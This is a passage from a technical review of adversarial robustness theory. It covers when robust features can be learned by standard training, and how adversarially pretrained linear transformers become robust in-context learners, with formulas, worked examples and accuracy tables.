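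*Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu, 2025) gives conditions under which the backbone needs no adversarial training. The setting is regression with ℓ2 attacks, where the expected target value depends on the input only through k directions. If the target value and the input's components along those directions are independent of the rest of the input, the best robust predictor uses the same k directions as the best ordinary one. The proof averages any predictor over the rest of the input, which never increases the worst-case loss. One can therefore learn the directions by standard training and train only the last layer adversarially.

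In the 401-feature example, if a standard backbone outputs both the reliable feature and the average of the weak ones, adversarial linear probing can put all the weight on the reliable one.

The model differs from real images because its independence assumption rules out overlapping clues, which are probably common in photographs. Suppose a faint texture identifies the class perfectly, and a large shape identifies it 90% of the time. Once the network has learned the texture, the shape doesn't improve its ordinary predictions, so standard training may not learn the shape, but a robust classifier would need it.

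### Adversarial pretraining across many tasks

The most recent theory concerns in-context learning, in which a transformer receives labelled examples of a new task and an unlabelled query, then predicts the query's label without changing any weights. In the robust version, the examples are clean and an attacker perturbs only the query.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, studied a one-layer linear transformer, which omits the softmax function that real transformers use. In each pretraining task, one reliable feature equals the label, and all the others are weakly related to it. The reliable feature changes from task to task, so the model has to identify it from the examples.

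The best weights have an exact solution. After standard pretraining, the transformer weights all features equally. After adversarial pretraining, it weights each feature roughly by how strongly that feature agrees with the label in the examples. The 401-feature setting has one strong feature with mean 0.8 and 400 weak features with mean 0.1. Under an attack of 0.2, equal weights keep the average score positive with up to 5 weak features, and weights proportional to the means do so with up to 47, but neither does with all 400. With larger perturbations in pretraining, the best transformer outputs zero for every input, even though a robust classifier for all the tasks exists.

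On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 21% to 34% and lowered clean accuracy from 68% to 64%. On pairs of handwritten digits, it raised robust accuracy from 4% to 72%.

In October 2026, Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proved a much stronger result for transformers with several layers. Each task has two classes with normally distributed inputs,

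$$x = y\,U a, \qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)$$

The mean μ and covariance Σ are the same in every task, but U is a random rotation, so the useful directions differ. With ε as the total ℓ2 limit, the best possible robust classifier weights the unrotated features by

$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \text{where } \tau \text{ solves } \;\tau\,\|(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\|_2=\varepsilon$$

For independent features with variances $\lambda_i$, the weights are $\mu_i/(\lambda_i+\tau)$. Without an attack, $\tau$ is zero, so a feature with a tiny mean can get a large weight if its variance is also tiny. Such a feature is useful but easy for an attacker to reverse. A larger $\tau$ reduces its weight.

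A calculation with two features shows how large the difference can be. Let one have mean 2 and variance 1, and the other mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. Each alone gives 97.7% clean accuracy. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, τ is about 0.3:

| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best without an attack | 2 and 20 | 99.8% | 23% |
| Best under attack | 1.54 and 0.65 | 98.1% | 93.8% |

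Kumano proves that adversarial pretraining on T tasks, with N examples per task, brings the error under attack on any new task of this kind to within order $1/\sqrt{T}+1/N$ of the lowest possible. The proof assumes that the model has at least as many layers as the informative features have distinct variances. Fewer layers can be enough in practice, since a two-layer model came close to the optimum in a simulation with ten distinct variances. Standard pretraining leads to the classifier that is best without an attack, so its error under attack stays above the optimum by a fixed amount, even with unlimited tasks and examples. The exception is when all the informative features have the same variance, because the same classifier is then best with and without an attack. When the variances differ, adversarial pretraining lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount that more data cannot remove.

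In simulations with 100 features, an ℓ2 limit of 0.8 and 1,000 examples per task, standard pretraining gave 98.4% clean and 45.1% robust accuracy, while adversarial pretraining gave 94.0% and 77.6%. The standard model's robust accuracy was higher with only 10 examples per task, at 63.5%, but varied widely between runs. More examples apparently helped it use the fragile features.

Kumano also trained ordinary six-layer transformers with softmax on pairs of image classes, and tested them on classes absent from pretraining:

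| Dataset | Standard, clean | Standard, attacked | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 77.4% | 27.6% | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | 78.0% | 23.8% | 74.6% | 62.4% |

These transformers take an image's top 512 principal components as input, rather than its pixels, and the attack changes only those components. Because they mostly describe coarse patterns, the input probably lacks many of the fine patterns that an image network might exploit.

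The theorem is even further from ordinary transfer. Its new tasks are rotated copies of the old ones, with the same mix of strong and fragile features, so a single τ works for all of them. Real target tasks differ in this mix, as the contrast between CIFAR-10 and bird species suggests. In-context learning also leaves the weights unchanged, so it is more like linear probing than full fine-tuning. The theorem therefore supports the idea that robustness can carry over to new tasks through a fixed model, but it doesn't cover fine-tuning the backbone on clean target images.
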